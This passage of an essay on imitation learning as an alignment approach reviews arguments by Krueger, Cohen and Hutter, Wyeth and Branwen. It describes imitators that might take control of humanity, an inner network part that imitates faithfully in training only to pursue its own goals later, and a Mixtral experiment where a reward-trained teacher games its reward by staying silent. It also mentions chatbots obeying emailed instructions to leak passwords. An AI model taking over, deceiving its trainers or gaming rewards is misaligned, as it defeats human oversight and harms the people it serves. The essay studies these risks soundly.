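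In this argument, the danger comes from learning part of a person's decision process. A simple formula that gave Pettifer's usual answers without planning would not have this problem unless someone told a program to maximise it. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. The mistakes might be fairly harmless, and developers might be able to restrict the model to prevent this kind of planning.

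Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, replied to Krueger's argument and five others. They argue more generally that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

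They restate Krueger's argument in four steps:

1. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. An imitator will find that some of the human actions in its training data are most simply described as the best possible way to achieve X.
3. In similar situations, it will do whatever best achieves X, even if no human would.
4. The best way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity, so that every resource can go towards X.

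Cohen and Hutter deny that any human actions fit the description in step 2. People may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure of finishing one. An AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell these two kinds of behaviour apart.

They also reject step 3, even if a few human actions happened to look perfectly planned. An imitator has to explain all its training data, and an explanation in which a human chose most of the actions but a perfect planner took over in a few situations would be strangely complicated. If an advanced imitator did start with a slightly wrong explanation, training should move it to the better one nearby.

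This is a convincing answer to the fear that an imitator will turn into an unlimited optimiser. It is less convincing about a limit that is slightly wrong, because training can correct the error only if the limit affected the recorded decisions. If every winter used up all the money Pettifer had saved, her files would not show whether she would keep saving after a mild one. An imitator that did keep saving would be stingy with some families, but it would be unlikely to threaten humanity.

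Other arguments concern what might develop inside an imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person working towards a goal must contain the ability to work towards goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Part of the imitator might calculate which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured without sending them.

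Another argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a part of the network with its own goals might imitate people perfectly during training so that it could pursue those goals later. Cohen and Hutter think training would tend to remove such a part, because the only useful thing it could do is approve an imitation that another part had produced, which requires no computation. They are less confident about this reply because it depends on the design of the network.

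Their general case also has a gap, because nobody has ever been able to take over the world, and so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence about who would if they could. The point about extinction is stronger, since few people want everyone to die. Pettifer's good conduct is evidence of how she behaves with a supervisor, a fixed budget and applicants who can complain, but a copy that ran every city's water supply would have far more power than she ever had.

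Cohen and Hutter's argument requires the imitator to match human decisions well, even in new situations, but not to learn one person's values or reasoning. The argument also does not show that a program that maximises a value model over the long term is safe, and Cohen and Hutter regard AI systems that plan this way as a serious danger.

### Keeping a reward-seeking program close to an imitator

Developers often want better results than imitation can provide. A common method is to train a model to imitate people, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues summarise this method as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" and show that it can fail because the imitator only estimates what the person would do.

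The penalty is usually based on KL divergence:

KL = average of log₂[ P(action | new program) / P(action | imitator) ]

The KL divergence is an average over the actions the new program takes. If the program always takes an action that the imitator would take one time in a thousand, the divergence is about 10 bits. If it ever takes an action that the imitator would never take, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on it rules that action out.

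If developers could compare the program with Pettifer herself, the limit would prevent it from doing anything she would never do. But an imitator can't be certain what she would never do in a new situation, so it has to give some probability to actions she would always reject. When developers compare the program with the imitator instead, the limit no longer completely prevents it from taking those actions.

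Cohen and colleagues prove that this penalty can be small for an ideal imitator, one that considers every possible explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to those that take less computer code to write. One explanation is that Pettifer will go on deciding as she always has. Another is that she will do so until two dams burst in one week, and will then do whatever maximises the reward. If two dams have never burst in one week, both explanations fit her record perfectly.

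If the second explanation needs 20 more bits of code than the first, the imitator must give it about a millionth of the weight. A reward-seeking program could behave normally until the dams burst and then pursue the reward without restraint, and the penalty of about 20 bits would apply only once. More records of Pettifer would hardly help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

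Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the program they trained played a teacher. The teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward.

The researchers used two limits on KL divergence. Even the stricter one allowed behaviour that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore their students that often. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral to the trained teacher 85% of the time under the stricter limit and 89% under the looser one.

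The behaviour in this experiment, a teacher staying silent, was rude but not catastrophic, and Mixtral was much weaker than current models. The experiment shows that a program can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but not that strategies for gaining power would be just as easy to exploit.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, suppose three models of Pettifer give an unusual request a 70%, 60% and 10% chance of being granted. The lowest probability is 10% for granting and 30% for refusing, so the imitator grants the request 10% of the time, refuses it 30% of the time, and asks her what to do the remaining 60% of the time.

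As long as one of the models is right about Pettifer, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she would. A program that had to stay close to it could not do anything she would never do. Pettifer would get fewer requests for help over time, but she would still have to be available to answer them, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

This approach depends on matching the person's decisions, and above all on identifying the decisions they would never make. If the reward is Pettifer's formula, only the limit stops the program from delaying requests to raise their scores.

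### Copying the whole person

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argues for copying a person's mind as closely as possible. A copy of someone's scanned brain, running on a computer, would probably care about the original person and share many of their aims. Nobody can make such a copy yet, so Wyeth proposes approximating one by training an imitator on a person's behaviour and recordings of their brain and body.

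A model with up-to-date brain recordings might only detect a decision the person had already made. Developers would therefore give it older and older recordings, so it would have to learn how the person reached decisions. Wyeth would also train it from scratch, because a large existing model might start out much more capable than the person.

The brain recordings are meant to address a problem that Wyeth takes from Yudkowsky. Running an exact copy of Pettifer's mind once would produce a plausible decision, but it would not show that she had a 73% chance of granting the request. Estimating that might take many runs. Training rewards an imitator for getting such probabilities right, so it may produce a system that is more intelligent than Pettifer and can predict her without thinking like her. That system might behave quite differently from her in a new situation. If the recordings gave enough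 information about the state of her brain, her decision would be much more certain, and simulating her might be the easiest way to predict it. Wyeth suspects, contrary to Cohen and Hutter, that imitation by very large networks would be unsafe without precautions of this kind.

Wyeth suggests in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that people could run a faithful simulation of an alignment researcher at high speed and have good reason to trust its work. This depends on the simulation matching the researcher's reasoning. If it had learned only what the researcher values, it might lack the habits of checking and reconsidering that stop the researcher from acting on a bad idea. Running it faster would then mean searching harder for actions that its model of those values rates highly.

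One reply to Wyeth's proposal was that the person's mental state changes while researchers collect the data, and that they never fully observe it. Pettifer's files would have this problem, because they mix decisions from before and after her mother went on dialysis. Brain recordings might help, but it is unclear how much data would be enough.

Wyeth accepts that a copy made once would drift away from the person it imitates, so it would have to keep studying her. He thinks the biggest obstacle is that the data must include everything in the outside world that affects the person's decisions, because otherwise the model has to predict the world as well as the person. Byrnes also objects that if the copy goes on learning by some added method, the argument that pure imitation is safe no longer applies to it.

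### A personal model that shares its user's values

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes a less ambitious copy. Developers would train a language model on one person's emails, notes and other records, and keep training it as the person used it. The model would do much of the person's work, screen messages for scams and ask questions when it was unsure. Branwen expects it to be harder to trick than an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot may follow an emailed instruction to send its user's passwords to a stranger, but a model that acts as the user would have no more reason to obey than the user would.

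Branwen argues that people could trust such a model as much as they trust themselves if it captured their personality, values and preferences, even without their memories. The argument depends mainly on the model sharing the person's values, although Branwen also wants it to do the right things for the right reasons.

Branwen thinks the main differences between people's personalities and moral values could be described in perhaps a few thousand bits, the most information that a few thousand yes-or-no answers could contain. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested give some reason for doubt, since they predicted individuals poorly even with hundreds of each person's answers. Branwen proposes better questions and continual training, which might improve on this, but there are no results yet. Branwen has founded a company to develop the idea and in summer 2026 was exploring a first prototype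 based on Branwen's own writing. Existing chatbots imitate that writing badly, by Branwen's account, despite having access to millions of words of it.

Branwen says these personal models cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment. For one user, the model's values only have to stay close enough for a lifetime, and the user can correct mistakes. But Branwen wants the model to make people a hundred times more productive while asking them only a few questions a day, and the suggested uses include political decisions and military oversight. If training produced only a simple value model, that model would make a huge number of decisions the user never saw.

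Asking questions protects the user only if the model can detect when it is unsure. Branwen suggests training several versions of the model and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the versions might miss the same possibility. For example, several models trained to imitate Marlow might all leave the advertisements up without asking her.
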